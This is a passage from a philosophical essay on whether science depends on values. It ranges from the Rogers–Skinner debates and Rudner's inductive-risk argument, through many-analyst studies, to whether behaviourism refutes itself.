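Critics who thought Skinner had dismissed values often replied that his own science depended on them. The American psychotherapist Carl Rogers made a version of this argument when he debated Skinner on the control of human behaviour at a meeting of psychologists in Chicago in September 1956. *Science* published the exchange that November as *Some Issues Concerning the Control of Human Behavior*.

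### Rogers and Skinner

Rogers argued that someone has to choose the purpose of any scientific project before it begins. Research can show how to achieve that purpose, but the choice "always and necessarily lies outside the scope of the scientific effort" (quoted in Dooley, *Kuhn and Psychology*). In his school example, if teachers value reading, writing and arithmetic, researchers can find out how best to teach them, and they can do the same for teachers who value problem-solving. They can also compare the two goals by measuring which contributes more to success at college. But then they are assuming that success at college is valuable, which they can test only against some further value.

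Rogers's *Implications of Recent Advances in Prediction and Control of Behavior* lists ways in which psychologists could already influence people. It also describes an experiment by Richard Crutchfield in which a majority opinion strongly influenced about a third of people's answers, even when it was clearly false. The people who held out resembled those who had grown up in democratic homes or had accepting teachers. Rogers concludes that psychologists know, to a considerable degree, how to produce either independent citizens or passive followers, and that teachers and the wider community will have to decide which they want.

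Skinner replied that he could "not quite agree" that science requires a prior choice of values. Ruiz and Roche leave out the "quite" when they quote him, which makes him sound more opposed to Rogers than he was. He said a metallurgist can study steel, and an engineer can design a bridge, without asking whether anyone should build one. People do ask such questions, but Skinner saw no need for a special act of choosing that science cannot study. He held that what Rogers called a subjective choice was behaviour and had causes. He said he could explain why he wanted mankind to survive only in the sense in which a physiologist could explain why he wanted to breathe.

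He said more about those causes when the two men met again in 1962, in a debate transcribed in Integral Life's *A Dialogue on Education and Control* (1976). Early people hunted because they could eat what they caught immediately. Farmers later learned to work in spring for food they would eat in autumn. Skinner thought that governments had similarly moved away from brute force because other methods worked better in the long run. On this view, people who decide what schools should teach are responding to even more remote consequences.

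Dooley thinks Rogers and Skinner talked past each other because they had different ideas of what psychology is. This seems right about freedom. Rogers offered his clients' experience of choosing as evidence that they were free, while Skinner took it as a sign that nobody had yet looked hard enough for the causes. But both could be right about purposes. Skinner was explaining how scientists come to have their purposes, and Rogers was denying that their results can justify those purposes. For example, a complete history of why an engineer wants to build a bridge would not show that the town should have one.

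Rogers overstated his case when he said that science can never test or evaluate the value a project serves. If a town is considering a bridge, a traffic survey may show that hardly anyone would use it, and the town may then give up the idea. The survey counts against the bridge only because people wanted it to be useful, so Rogers could answer that the decision depends on a further value. But many disagreements about purposes are about whether a project would serve some further value, and evidence can settle them.

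His argument also does not show that values affect the research itself. Steel has the same strength whether someone studies it to build a bridge or a gun. To show that values affect what scientists conclude, a critic has to find them at some later point in the work.

### Problems and methods

Three years before the Chicago debate, the philosopher Richard Rudner had set aside arguments like Rogers's as too weak. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), he noted the usual reply that people decide to have a science, or to study one problem and not another, before the research starts, so these decisions are not part of scientific method. He also thought it was not enough to point out that scientists have human biases, because his opponents agreed and said that scientists should try to reduce them.

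The choice of problem can still affect what people believe. From the 1950s, American tobacco companies paid for much research into causes of disease other than smoking, such as heredity. Such studies can be entirely sound, but if one group pays for a hundred of them and few people pay for studies of smoking, the public will get a misleading picture from accurate results. Behaviour analysts, who carry on Skinner's kind of research, face similar pressures. Ruiz and Roche cite Zuriff's suggestion that in the short term scientists study whatever they find most rewarding, and add that economic, social and political conditions influence this.

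Moral limits on method also affect which evidence exists. Researchers may not randomly assign a thousand children to smoke for forty years, so they had to establish the dangers of smoking from animal experiments and from comparisons between smokers and non-smokers. Tobacco companies exploited the lack of a randomised experiment by saying that nobody had proved the link. The ban on such an experiment rests on a value judgement, and it made the conclusion harder to reach, but it did not change how strongly the available evidence supported that conclusion.

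### Standards for a good theory

Scientists also need standards for choosing between theories that fit much of the same evidence. In a lecture published in 1977, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn listed five: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness in suggesting new research. He said they work as values rather than rules, because two scientists can accept all five and still disagree about how to apply them or which matters most.

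His example was astronomy. When Copernicus proposed in 1543 that the earth goes round the sun, his system predicted the positions of the planets no more accurately than Ptolemy's ancient one and was not much easier to calculate with. But it explained more simply why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, which happens when the earth overtakes them or they overtake the earth. Astronomers therefore had a good reason to change systems if they cared about simple explanations, but little reason if they cared mainly about easy calculation.

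Standards like these are values in a thin sense, since someone who calls a theory simple is not saying that it is morally good. Some of them can also be defended by their results. Suppose a researcher has ten slightly inaccurate measurements that lie close to a straight line. She could draw a curve with enough bends to pass through all ten, but it would usually predict the eleventh measurement worse than the line does, because the bends fit the measurement errors. If she chooses the line for this reason, she prefers simplicity for the sake of accuracy. That defence doesn't extend to every case in which scientists call a theory simple, and anyone who makes it assumes that accuracy is worth having.

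Some researchers want political values to count alongside these standards. Ruiz and Roche describe the work of Helen Longino and Ruth Doell, who criticised theories that hormones determine how boys and girls behave. Longino and Doell wrote that when a model of the brain and behaviour conflicted with their political commitments, they let the commitments guide their choice. Ruiz and Roche approve of this openness, which does help readers judge the research. A political commitment seems unobjectionable as a reason to investigate a neglected model, but it is much harder to accept as a reason to believe the model, since people with opposite politics could use the same reason to believe its rival.

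### How much evidence is enough

Rudner thought that scientists cannot avoid using moral values when they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so to accept one they have to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we should want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of some poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

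A calculation shows how this works, though Rudner did not give one himself. Suppose a drug company must either release a batch or destroy it, and let *p* be the probability that the batch is safe. Releasing a contaminated batch would do harm *H*, and destroying a safe one would waste *W*. If the company releases the batch, its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *H*. If it destroys the batch, its expected loss is *p* × *W*. Releasing has the smaller expected loss when

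*p* > *H* / (*H* + *W*).

Suppose a contaminated batch would kill ten people, the company counts each death as a loss of $9.9 million, and a batch costs $1 million to replace. Then *H* is $99 million, *W* is $1 million, and the company should be more than 99% sure that a batch is safe before releasing it. If tests make it only 95% sure, the expected loss is $4.95 million from releasing the batch and $0.95 million from destroying it, so the company should destroy it.

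A second company has the same drug and the same test results but counts each death as a loss of only $0.9 million. For this company *H* is $9 million and the threshold is 90%. The expected loss from releasing the batch is $0.45 million, and the expected loss from destroying it is still $0.95 million, so the second company releases the batch. The two companies agree about every fact, including the probability that the drug is safe. With buckles, where selling a faulty batch might cost $2,000 in refunds and scrapping a good one $1,000, the company should sell the batch if the probability that it is good is over about 67%.

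Many people would refuse to put a price on a death, or would object to adding up losses in this way. They still have to decide when a drug is safe enough to sell, and they can't decide this from test results alone.

Rudner found the same kind of decision in statistics. Researchers commonly call a result significant if they would get one at least as large less than 5% of the time were there no real effect. A textbook he quoted said there was "nothing sacred" about such levels. Particle physicists usually announce a discovery only when that probability is below about 1 in 3.5 million. They have reasons besides the consequences of a mistake, such as the very large number of places where they look for an effect, so not every difference in thresholds comes from a moral judgement.

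Rudner also wondered how sure the makers of the first atomic bomb had needed to be that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that the physicist Arthur Compton had told her he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the earth had come out at more than about three in a million. By her account, someone had consciously set a threshold, though nothing in physics explains why it should be three in a million rather than three in a billion.

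### Whether scientists can leave the decision to others

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that anyone who accepts hypotheses must make value judgements, but denied that accepting them is a scientist's job. He thought a scientist should say how probable a hypothesis is and leave other people to act on it. For example, if a batch of polio vaccine may contain live virus, doctors who mean to give it to children need to be surer of it than vets who mean to give it to animals. The scientist who tests the vaccine may not know who will use it, so she has no single measure of how serious a mistake would be. Weather forecasters already work much as Jeffrey recommended, since they announce a 30% chance of rain and leave people to make their own plans.

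Rudner answered this proposal before Jeffrey made it. He argued that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis is 95% probable has accepted a second hypothesis, that the evidence supports the first to that degree, and that she needs to be sure enough of that too. This is not true of every degree of belief, since someone can be fairly confident that it will rain without having reached any conclusion about her own confidence. But a scientist who publishes a figure has to decide that her calculations are reliable enough for others to use, and a mistake could hurt them.

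The philosopher Heather Douglas gave Rudner's side a better argument in 2000. She pointed out that scientists make uncertain decisions long before they calculate a probability. Her main case was research on dioxins, poisonous compounds that some industrial processes produce as waste. In 1978 Richard Kociba and colleagues at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats fed the most poisonous dioxin. They examined slides of the rats' livers and counted tumours in 18 of the 50 females on the middle dose. A pathologist who re-examined the slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 counted 27. A panel working for the paper industry, whose mills released dioxins, counted 9 in 1990.

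Pathologists had revised their classification of liver growths before the last count, so values and funding can't explain the whole difference. Douglas's argument does not depend on anyone having been biased. Some slides are hard to classify, and a pathologist has to decide how to handle them. If he tends to call doubtful growths tumours, he makes needless regulation more likely, while if he tends to call them harmless, he puts people exposed to dioxins at greater risk. Any probability later calculated from the counts will depend on his decisions.

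In *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry*, Nagel considers the charge that social scientists' values control how they assess evidence. He distinguishes judging how well something fits a description from judging whether it is good, though people call both value judgements. A vet who decides that a dog is anaemic makes the first kind of judgement, and she need not disapprove of anaemia to make it. Pathologists mostly make this kind of judgement when they examine slides. Douglas claims that in doubtful cases they also have a reason to consider which mistake would be worse.

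Scientists can reduce the problem by reporting more of their uncertainty, as the philosopher Gregor Betz argued in 2013. They could publish all three tumour counts and show how the estimated risk changes with each. This preserves a weaker form of Jeffrey's division of labour. Someone still has to decide which counts are careful enough to include, but that decision will often be easy, and many scientific conclusions are so secure that no reasonable view of the harm from a mistake would change them.

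Douglas also held that values may affect how much evidence a scientist asks for, but may not take the place of evidence. A pathologist who hopes that dioxin is safe cannot count his hope as a reason to think a growth is harmless. This rule would also exclude believing a theory of gender because it suits one's politics. The rule is sensible, but people who care about a result may find it hard to follow, because they can ask for more evidence whenever they dislike what they have.

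### When many teams analyse the same data

If values often influenced results, researchers with different values should reach different conclusions from the same evidence. In 2018 Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues published an experiment in which 29 teams analysed the same data to find out whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain, and every referee they had played under in their careers.

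One team estimated that the odds of a red card were 11% lower for players with dark skin, and another estimated that they were almost three times as high. The middle estimate was that the odds were 31% higher. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against players with dark skin, and nine found no significant difference. The teams used different statistical methods and, between them, allowed for 21 different combinations of other factors, such as a player's position or league.

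The analysts' prior beliefs about whether there was racism did not explain the differences in their results, and neither did their expertise or the ratings other teams gave their methods. Those beliefs were about a fact, not moral values, so the study leaves open whether values had some influence. It does show that competent people can disagree widely over technical choices. For instance, defenders commit more fouls than strikers, so it seems right to allow for position. But if coaches' prejudices affect who plays in defence, allowing for position might hide part of the effect of prejudice.

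A larger study, published in 2025 by Elliot Gould and colleagues, supports this reading. It had 174 teams of ecologists and evolutionary biologists analyse data on one of two questions. Some teams asked whether blue tit chicks grow less when they have more siblings in the nest. On average they found that the chicks do, but individual results ranged from a strong effect to none, and a few showed the opposite effect. The other teams asked whether grass cover affects the number of eucalyptus seedlings. Most found little effect, but about a third of the results were statistically significant, in one direction or the other. These questions have little to do with politics and few people have strong moral feelings about them, so most of the variation must come from other judgement calls.

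Immigration is a better subject for detecting the influence of values. In a 2022 study by Nate Breznau and colleagues, 73 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. Their answers ranged from a clear reduction to a clear increase. More than 95% of the variation remained unexplained even after the organisers listed every identifiable decision the teams made. The researchers' attitudes to immigration explained very little of the variation.

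George Borjas and Breznau later re-examined 71 of these teams, in results first circulated in December 2024. Teams who favoured immigration tended to find that it increased support for welfare, and teams who opposed it tended to find the reverse. The difference came largely from how they had designed their analyses, and other participants gave lower ratings to the methods of teams with strong views on either side. This is some of the most direct evidence that researchers' values can affect their findings. It doesn't contradict the earlier paper, because attitudes can shift the average result even when most of the variation has other causes. But comparatively few of the researchers opposed immigration, and their opinions were not randomly assigned, so people with different politics may also have differed in training or methods.

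In these studies, most disagreement came from technical judgements, and political values added to it where the subject was political. The remedy for both is to have several teams analyse the data and publish their choices. Researchers can find out how much influence values have had, just as they can with other sources of error.

### How behaviour analysts choose their goals

Behaviour analysts cannot treat the choice of purpose as a step before their work, because much of that work, like the token economies, consists of changing what people do. In 1972 Richard Winett and Robin Winkler reviewed recent studies of behaviour modification in schools and complained that researchers had mostly been teaching children to "be still, be quiet, be docile". The studies showed that the methods worked, but Winett and Winkler asked why anyone wanted such quiet children. Rogers had raised much the same question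 about passive followers.

In 1978 Montrose Wolf, the first editor of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, proposed a way to deal with such questions. He noted that the journal existed to publish socially important work but that behaviour analysts had no measure of importance. He suggested that researchers ask the people concerned whether a programme's goals are what society wants, whether participants find the procedures acceptable, and whether they are satisfied with the results, including unplanned ones. He called this social validity. Wolf knew that his proposal would make many behaviourists uneasy because they distrusted subjective opinions as data.

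A 1976 study by Neil Minkin and colleagues, including Wolf, shows how the method could work. The researchers wanted to teach conversation to girls in a home for young offenders. To find out what good conversation was, they recorded other girls and women talking and asked adults from the community to rate the recordings. Speakers got better ratings when they asked questions and gave positive feedback. The researchers used these ratings to decide what to teach, rather than simply assuming they knew which behaviour was worth teaching. They then taught four girls to do both things, and the adults rated the girls' conversation more highly afterwards.

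Wolf's method treats people's values as evidence, as Skinner thought a science of behaviour should. Researchers can use it to learn what a community wants, but communities sometimes want bad things. In 1974 Wolf's old journal published a study by George Rekers and Ivar Lovaas of a boy of nearly five whose parents worried that he was too feminine. The researchers gave him tokens for play they considered masculine and penalised him for play they considered feminine. In 2020 the journal published a formal expression of concern about the article. The boy's parents had wanted the treatment, and in 1974 many of their neighbours would probably have approved, so the goal might well have been judged socially valid in a survey.

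Asking the boy would have been an improvement, but what clients say is not always reliable either. As Skinner's own example of the happy slave shows, if a programme can change what people want, their satisfaction at the end may be one of its effects.

Ruiz and Roche discuss a different approach, functional contextualism, which the psychologist Steven Hayes set out in 1993. Hayes wanted scientists to state their goals before they begin, and to judge an analysis by whether it achieves them. He held that nobody can justify an ultimate goal, because any justification appeals to a further one, so scientists can only say what their goals are. His examples of goals included making sense of the world and helping the species to survive, but also looking intelligent and getting put into a mental hospital.

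This takes Rogers's point about purposes to its extreme, and Ruiz and Roche find the result worrying. On their account, a functional contextualist need not defend his goals to other people and may even keep them private. They compare this to Machiavelli's advice that a prince should do whatever his purposes require, though they add that the two views are not the same and that contextualists may behave as well as anyone else. They point out that Skinner at least offered survival as a public standard, whatever its faults.

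Ruiz and Roche base their own proposal on the American philosopher John Dewey's view that communities should settle moral and scientific questions by free discussion. Behaviour analysts would debate their goals openly, try hard to understand people who disagree, and include as many of those affected as possible. This could have helped in 1972, when Winett and Winkler made their colleagues defend goals that many of them had taken for granted. It would also bring in outside critics, whom Wolf's questionnaires might miss. Ruiz and Roche recommend this as a fair way to reach agreement, but say that, as pragmatists, they are not looking for answers that are ultimately true or right.

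### Needing values and having true ones

Football referees need the offside rule to do their job, but nobody thinks the rule is a truth independent of football. Scientists could depend on values in the same way. Rogers, Rudner and Douglas give good reasons to think that scientists must have purposes and must sometimes weigh one mistake against another, but their arguments do not depend on which purposes or weights a scientist has. The drug company that counted a death as a loss of $0.9 million met Rudner's requirement as fully as the company that counted it as $9.9 million. Most people would say the first figure is far too low, but to defend that opinion they would have to argue about the value of a life, and Rudner's point about evidence would not help them.

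Even an error theorist working in a toxicology laboratory could demand strong evidence of safety because she does not want people to die, without believing that anyone's death is objectively bad. It is less clear whether she could also say that people ought to believe her results, because some philosophers argue that evidence itself involves an "ought".

Rudner wanted scientists to learn which value decisions they ought to make, which his argument does not establish. He called for "a science of ethics", which he thought would take many generations even to launch. Skinner believed that he had already begun one. He could have accepted Rudner's argument without changing his view of values, since he never denied that scientists have them. He would have said that what scientists count as a serious mistake depends on what has reinforced them, and this would not change the result of the calculation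 about the drug.

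## Whether the claim defeats itself

Some critics argued not only that science needs values, but also that anyone who asserts Skinner's view of human beings removes the grounds for asserting it. Such a claim is self-defeating, but it may still be true. If a newspaper prints a notice telling readers to believe nothing in the paper, a reader who believes the notice has no reason left to rely on the notice, yet the paper may still be full of errors.

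Critics have based the charge of self-defeat on Skinner's recommendations, his account of why people speak, and what it means for evidence to support a claim. These arguments need separate answers.

### Recommending a better culture

Chomsky's essay at chomsky.info reduces the outlook he was attacking to a few lines. Science has revealed that it is an illusion to speak of freedom and dignity, since genes and past reinforcement fully determine what people do. Therefore we should use the best behavioural technology to control behaviour in the common interest. Chomsky went on to ask what scientific standing this doctrine had and what social functions it served. But his summary also moves from an illusion to a "should", and a critic can turn that into a charge of contradiction:

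1. Skinner holds that no value judgement is true.
2. He says that a culture designed with the help of behavioural science would be better than the present one, and that people should build it.
3. Both of these statements are value judgements.
4. So by his own account, neither of them is true.

The first premise is wrong about Skinner. In *About Behaviorism*, Skinner (1974) listed twenty common statements about behaviourism that he believed were wrong, including the claim that it regards abstract ideas such as morality or justice as fictions. If a better culture is one that is more likely to survive, then some cultures really are better than others, and he can say so without contradicting himself. His recommendation gives no reason to act to someone who does not care whether the culture survives, but that does not make it inconsistent.

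A reviewer in Partisan Review made a more careful complaint. The reviewer credited Skinner with seeing that many social commentators take people's wants for granted without asking where they come from. But the reviewer argued that even if psychologists traced all behaviour to genes and environment, people would still have to decide what to do with the resulting science. Rogers had said much the same in 1956. This argument is a reason to think that Skinner's science is incomplete as a guide to action, a conclusion he could accept or deny without contradicting himself.

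The argument works better against an error theorist who also gives advice. Mackie argued in *Ethics* that there are no objective values, and then spent most of the book on what morality people should have. If he used "should" there in what he took to be its ordinary sense, his theory implies that his own recommendations are false. He answered that a person can reject objective values and still hold strong and quite conventional moral views, so long as he regards them as attitudes and policies. Similarly, someone who wants her neighbours to help pay for a fire engine can point out that any of their houses might burn. She is relying on what they want, and need not claim that a person indifferent to fire has made a mistake about value.

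An error theorist who says that all moral judgements are false, and that people therefore have a moral duty to stop making them, cannot use this answer, because he has made one of the judgements he calls false. He must give up either the theory or the advice, but we cannot tell which from the contradiction alone.

### If all speech is conditioned

In his writings of the 1960s, Rogers described an exchange with Skinner at a conference where Skinner had read a paper. Rogers told him that, as he understood the paper, Skinner might think he had chosen to come and had a purpose in speaking, but these thoughts were illusory. On this reading, Skinner had made marks on paper and emitted sounds because his genes and past environment had made it rewarding to do so, and Skinner as a person played no part. Skinner replied that he would not go into whether he had any choice, but he accepted this description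 of his presence there.

Rogers evidently expected readers to find the answer absurd, but it was the consistent one. Skinner later wrote that it would be absurd for a behaviourist to claim any exemption from his own analysis. The critic therefore needs an argument that accepting the description does some damage:

1. If radical behaviourism is true, genes and past consequences cause everything that people say.
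2. So if radical behaviourism is true, they also cause behaviourists to say that it is.
3. If causes of this kind make people say something, the fact that they say it gives nobody a reason to believe it.
4. So if radical behaviourism is true, the fact that behaviourists say so gives nobody a reason to believe it.

In *About Behaviorism*, Skinner listed an even stronger form of the charge among twenty misunderstandings of behaviourism. According to this version, a behaviourist says only what his conditioning makes him say, so what he says "cannot be true". This is a mistake, since a child who learned her multiplication tables to earn gold stars still gets them right.

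The philosopher Tibor Machan, in *Skinner vs. Freedom, Dignity, and Liberty*, made the argument more carefully. He granted that listeners can judge whether what a person says in his sleep is true, even though the sleeper cannot help saying it. But if nobody can ever help what they say, he argued, the listeners are in the same position as the sleeper. One person has to say determinism is true, another has to deny it, and anyone who tries to settle the question will also say whatever he has to. Machan concluded that nobody could ever find out whether determinism is true, though he accepted that this would not prove people are free.

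Machan overlooked the difference between causes that depend on how things are and causes that do not. Suppose a girl in a fishing village calls out "Storm coming" on some cloudy mornings, and a storm follows half of all cloudy mornings. Her neighbours have thanked her when she was right and scolded her when she was wrong, so she now calls out on 90% of the cloudy mornings before a storm and on 20% of the others. In 1,000 cloudy mornings, she will call out before 450 of the 500 storms and on 100 of the 500 mornings without one, so a storm will follow 450 of her 550 calls, or about 82%. Her silence is informative too, because a storm will follow only 50 of the 450 mornings when she stays quiet, or about 11%.

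In a second village, the neighbours enjoy the excitement and reward a girl for calling out even when no storm follows. She calls out on 90% of cloudy mornings, whether or not a storm is coming. Over 1,000 cloudy mornings, she calls out 900 times, and a storm follows 450 of those calls. Hearing her doesn't help anyone predict a storm, since storms follow half of all cloudy mornings anyway.

The general formula uses three numbers. Let *p* be the probability that a statement is true before anyone makes it, *a* the chance that people make it if it is true, and *b* the chance that they make it if it is false. Once they have made it, the probability that it is true is

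*p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*).

This is higher than *p* whenever *a* is greater than *b*, provided the answer was not already certain. Conditioning caused both girls to speak, and the formula does not include whether they could have helped it. The second girl's calls are not evidence of a storm because she would have made them just as often without one. So the third step of the critic's argument is false as a general rule. Debunking arguments about morality depend on the same distinction between responses that vary with the facts and responses that don't.

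The listeners can be conditioned too. If fishermen who ignore the first girl tend to lose their boats, and those who heed the second waste many good days, the people of each village will learn how much to trust their girl. They can settle a disagreement about the girls this way even though none of them could help what they said.

Skinner called speech like the first girl's a tact, meaning roughly a spoken response that some object or event brings about. According to a passage quoted in *Is Reference a Relation of Equivalence or Sameness?*, he thought tacts benefit the listener by "extending his contact with the environment", and that communities establish them for this reason. In this case, the fishermen learn about clouds that only the girl has seen.

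Only some of behaviourists' own statements resemble the first girl's calls. If the patients had kept working when the tokens came free, Ayllon and Azrin would presumably not have reported that they stopped. But some of the students who later tried Verplanck's experiment on conversation invented their results, and their reports were no better than the second girl's calls. It is also hard to think of an observation that would have kept Skinner from saying that environments explain almost everything artists and statesmen achieve. This is a good reason to distrust the statement, but it has nothing to do with his remarks having causes.

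### Talking about talking

We know how reliable the two girls are because the example gives the figures. In real life, someone would have to compare their calls with the storms, and by Skinner's account conditioning would also have produced that person's reports. The critic may therefore say that the behaviourist has only moved the problem from the girls to the person who checks them.

In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's extract from *The Operational Analysis of Psychological Terms*, Skinner answered that "talking about talking is no more circular than thinking about thinking". He did not claim to have ruled out circularity, but he said that psychologists could make progress in analysing speech and would eventually be able to include what they themselves said as scientists.

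This is a fair reply, because every theory of how people form beliefs has the same feature. A philosopher who examines whether reasoning is reliable has to reason. An eye surgeon uses her own eyes to study eyesight, and she may discover that everyone, herself included, has a blind spot. This discovery does not undermine itself, because it gives her no reason to think that she missed the evidence for it. A theory would undermine itself if it implied that the methods used to establish it were worthless, but saying only that those methods have causes does not imply this.

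If a psychologist's analysis is itself behaviour, another psychologist can analyse it, a third can analyse the second's analysis, and so on. In *Mentalism, Behavior-Behavior Relations, and a Behavior-Analytic View of the Purposes of Science*, the psychologists Steven Hayes and Aaron Brownstein (1986) warn that this regress could paralyse a science of behaviour. They propose to stop as soon as an analysis makes prediction and control possible in principle. Much the same rule would let the fishermen stop asking why the girl calls out once they can rely on her to save their boats. The rule is sensible, but it works only for people who want what the analysis helps them to do.

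### The debate with Blanshard

In *The Problem of Consciousness*, a published debate with Skinner, the American philosopher Brand Blanshard (1967) said that "no behaviorist behaves as if his theory were true", though he did not call behaviourism strictly self-refuting. A behaviourist at the dentist, for example, accepts an anaesthetic. Blanshard saw no reason why someone would want to avoid pain more than a million other movements of matter if pain is just one more of them. The patient wants to avoid how it feels, so either he admits this and gives up behaviourism or "his own conduct refutes him".

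The argument depends on Blanshard's view, which Skinner denied, that pain cannot be a physical event. In any case, a theorist's conduct does not refute the theory, just as a doctor who smokes does not refute the evidence that smoking causes cancer.

Blanshard came closer to a self-reference argument when he borrowed Descartes's point that nobody can coherently doubt that he is conscious, because to doubt is to be conscious. This would defeat someone who denied consciousness altogether. Skinner answered that Descartes could not really have begun with "I think, therefore I am", since he had to begin as a baby, and other people had to teach him the words. That explains how Descartes learned to make the statement but doesn't settle whether he could have been wrong about it. Skinner's better defence was that he accepted private events and questioned only what they were and what they explained.

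Skinner's best-known phrase about his general position comes from the debate. He said that people who study behaviour produce more of it, and that "in thus behaving about behaving" they may raise some tricky problems, which have counterparts in thinking about thinking. Blanshard did not address this in his closing remarks.

A different part of the exchange should have worried Skinner more. Blanshard said behaviourism implied that Newton's ideas about gravitation never affected what he wrote. Skinner agreed and saw nothing absurd in it. He said the ideas Newton did not quite express had not caused the ones he did express. He also believed teachers would do better to arrange an environment in which pupils say original things than to try to stimulate their minds.

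To believe something on the basis of evidence, a person has to believe it because of the evidence. Suppose a juror hears a convincing case against a man but votes to convict because she dislikes his face. Her verdict is correct, but she did not reach it from the evidence. If thinking about evidence never influences anyone's conclusions, every juror who relies on such thinking is in her position, and so is every scientist, including Skinner.

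Skinner can answer part of this. The evidence, such as film of the robbery, is in the juror's environment and can make her say "guilty" without an inner agent. He has more trouble explaining a long chain of reasoning, because the middle steps are not in the environment until she produces them. If she writes each line down, it becomes a stimulus that affects what she writes next. Skinner could say the same of lines she only says to herself, but then something private would have helped cause something public, which he denied in Newton's case.

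Skinner would have lost little by giving up the denial. Radical behaviourists have to hold that the causes of behaviour lead back to genes and environment, but they can accept that something in between also has an effect. Blanshard pointed out that earlier events cause every chug of a car's engine, yet the car still needs the engine to run.

Blanshard also complained that Skinner had not addressed values in his reply. He asked why anyone in a behaviourist's world should avoid making others suffer if their suffering was only "a mentalistic unreality". He added that Skinner was fortunately a very kind man, though this made him an unreasonable behaviourist. Skinner did not think suffering was unreal, but he could have made that clear.

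### Malcolm and the act of asserting

The philosopher Norman Malcolm argued in *The Conceivability of Mechanism* (1968) that nobody can consistently assert that human beings are mechanisms. He imagined a theory of the nervous system that explains every bodily movement not produced by an outside force, without mentioning anyone's desires or intentions. "Mechanism" was his name for the view that such a theory is true.

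Malcolm considered a man who turns a doorknob. If a hidden motor opens the door at that moment, and turning the knob has no effect on the motor, the man does not open the door. If a second motor turns the knob, he does not turn it either. He can still say that he moved his hand. But if the theory of the nervous system explains the movement of his hand without mentioning his intention, Malcolm thought that we could no longer properly say that he moved it.

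Speech also consists of bodily movements, and asserting something means saying it intentionally. So, Malcolm argued, if mechanism is true, nobody asserts anything, and anyone who did assert that mechanism is true would be a counterexample to it. Nobody could have reasons of his own for asserting it either, so nobody could put it forward on rational grounds.

Malcolm thought that mechanism itself is not contradictory, because the universe could have contained only creatures whose every movement the theory explained. In his view, the contradiction lies in "Mechanism is true and someone asserts it." He compared asserting mechanism to saying "I am unconscious", which may be true of a person although he cannot sensibly say it. Other people can say that the person is unconscious, but no human being could assert mechanism without making an exception for himself.

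Malcolm was arguing against a theory of the nervous system, and Skinner preferred to explain behaviour without one. But a critic can make the same argument against Skinner by replacing "nervous system" with "history of consequences". Both versions depend on the claim that if a movement has a complete physical explanation, the person's intention cannot also explain it.

That step is doubtful. A calculator shows 12 because of the currents in its circuits, and also because someone has used it to add 5 and 7. The philosopher Alvin Goldman replied to Malcolm in 1969 that the two kinds of explanation can be compatible if laws link wants to brain states. Suppose a man climbs a ladder because he wants his hat. If he had not wanted it, his brain would have been in a different state and he would have stayed on the ground. So the want still makes a difference, even though events in his brain completely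 explain the climb.

Malcolm had considered the idea that mental states are brain states, and thought it too implausible to help. But in a postscript he admitted that he was not entirely convinced by his own argument, because he did not believe he had proved the two explanations incompatible. He hoped someone would convincingly defend their compatibility.

Skinner had another answer to the charge of self-contradiction. In his debate with Blanshard, he described reinforcement as "a more effective formulation of purpose". On this view, the man turns the knob on purpose if he turns it because turning knobs has opened doors for him before. Malcolm would no doubt have said that this leaves out what he meant by an intention. But a behaviourist who analyses purpose this way need not say that nobody acts purposefully, so he can assert his theory without contradiction.

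The philosopher Paul Churchland defended a more radical position in 1981, that beliefs and desires belong to a mistaken theory of the mind and do not exist. Critics asked whether he believed this, implying that the claim refuted itself. He answered with a parody based on biologists' former view that living things contain a vital spirit. A defender of that view tells a sceptic that his denial refutes itself, because a man without vital spirit would be dead, and a dead man's words mean nothing. The argument fails because it assumes that life requires vital spirit, which the sceptic denies. Churchland thought his critics begged the question in the same way, by assuming that a statement has meaning only if it expresses a belief.

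The parody shows that someone can reject the usual account of an activity while taking part in it. It is persuasive partly because biologists now have a better account of what makes things alive. Someone who denies that there are beliefs and intentions still needs another account of how asserting that a storm is coming differs from making a noise. Skinner's account of tacts at least begins to provide one.

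### What evidence has to do with "ought"

Machan also argued that determinists contradict themselves when they say people ought to accept determinism. He thought that "ought" makes sense only if people are free to accept or refuse. This is doubtful where beliefs are concerned. Someone looking at a lit lamp cannot choose to believe it is off, but we would still say she ought to believe it is on.

Anyone who says that science has shown values to be illusory may have trouble with the word "ought" even without the assumption about freedom. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued from the early 1980s that science depends on values of its own. In his view, to call a theory coherent and simple is, in the right setting, to say that accepting it is justified, and therefore that one ought to accept it. In 1922 Alfred North Whitehead published a theory of gravity that agreed with Einstein's about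 all the familiar observations. Putnam pointed out that physicists accepted Einstein's theory and rejected Whitehead's about fifty years before anyone thought of an observation that would decide between them. He concluded that they had judged Whitehead's theory too implausible to take seriously, and that this was a value judgement.

A self-reference argument can start from Putnam's point:

1. If values are illusory, no judgement about what anyone ought to do or believe is true.
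2. To say that evidence supports a claim is to say that people who have the evidence ought to believe the claim.
3. So if values are illusory, it is never true that evidence supports a claim.
4. In particular, it is not true that evidence supports the claim that values are illusory.

An error theorist could accept Rudner's point about weighing one mistake against another, but saying that she has any evidence involves Putnam's "ought".

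The philosopher Terence Cuneo used the same idea to make a positive case for moral realism in *The Normative Web* (2007). He argued that if there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts, meaning facts about what people have reason to believe. Since he held that there are epistemic facts, he concluded that there are moral facts too. He thought that people who deny epistemic facts contradict themselves if they claim to have reasons for the denial, and that if they claim to have none, nobody else needs to be troubled by it.

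### Whether moral and epistemic norms stand or fall together

An error theorist can reply that the first premise does not describe her, because she denies only moral values. She can keep other values, just as an astronomer who thinks astrology is false can keep doing astronomy.

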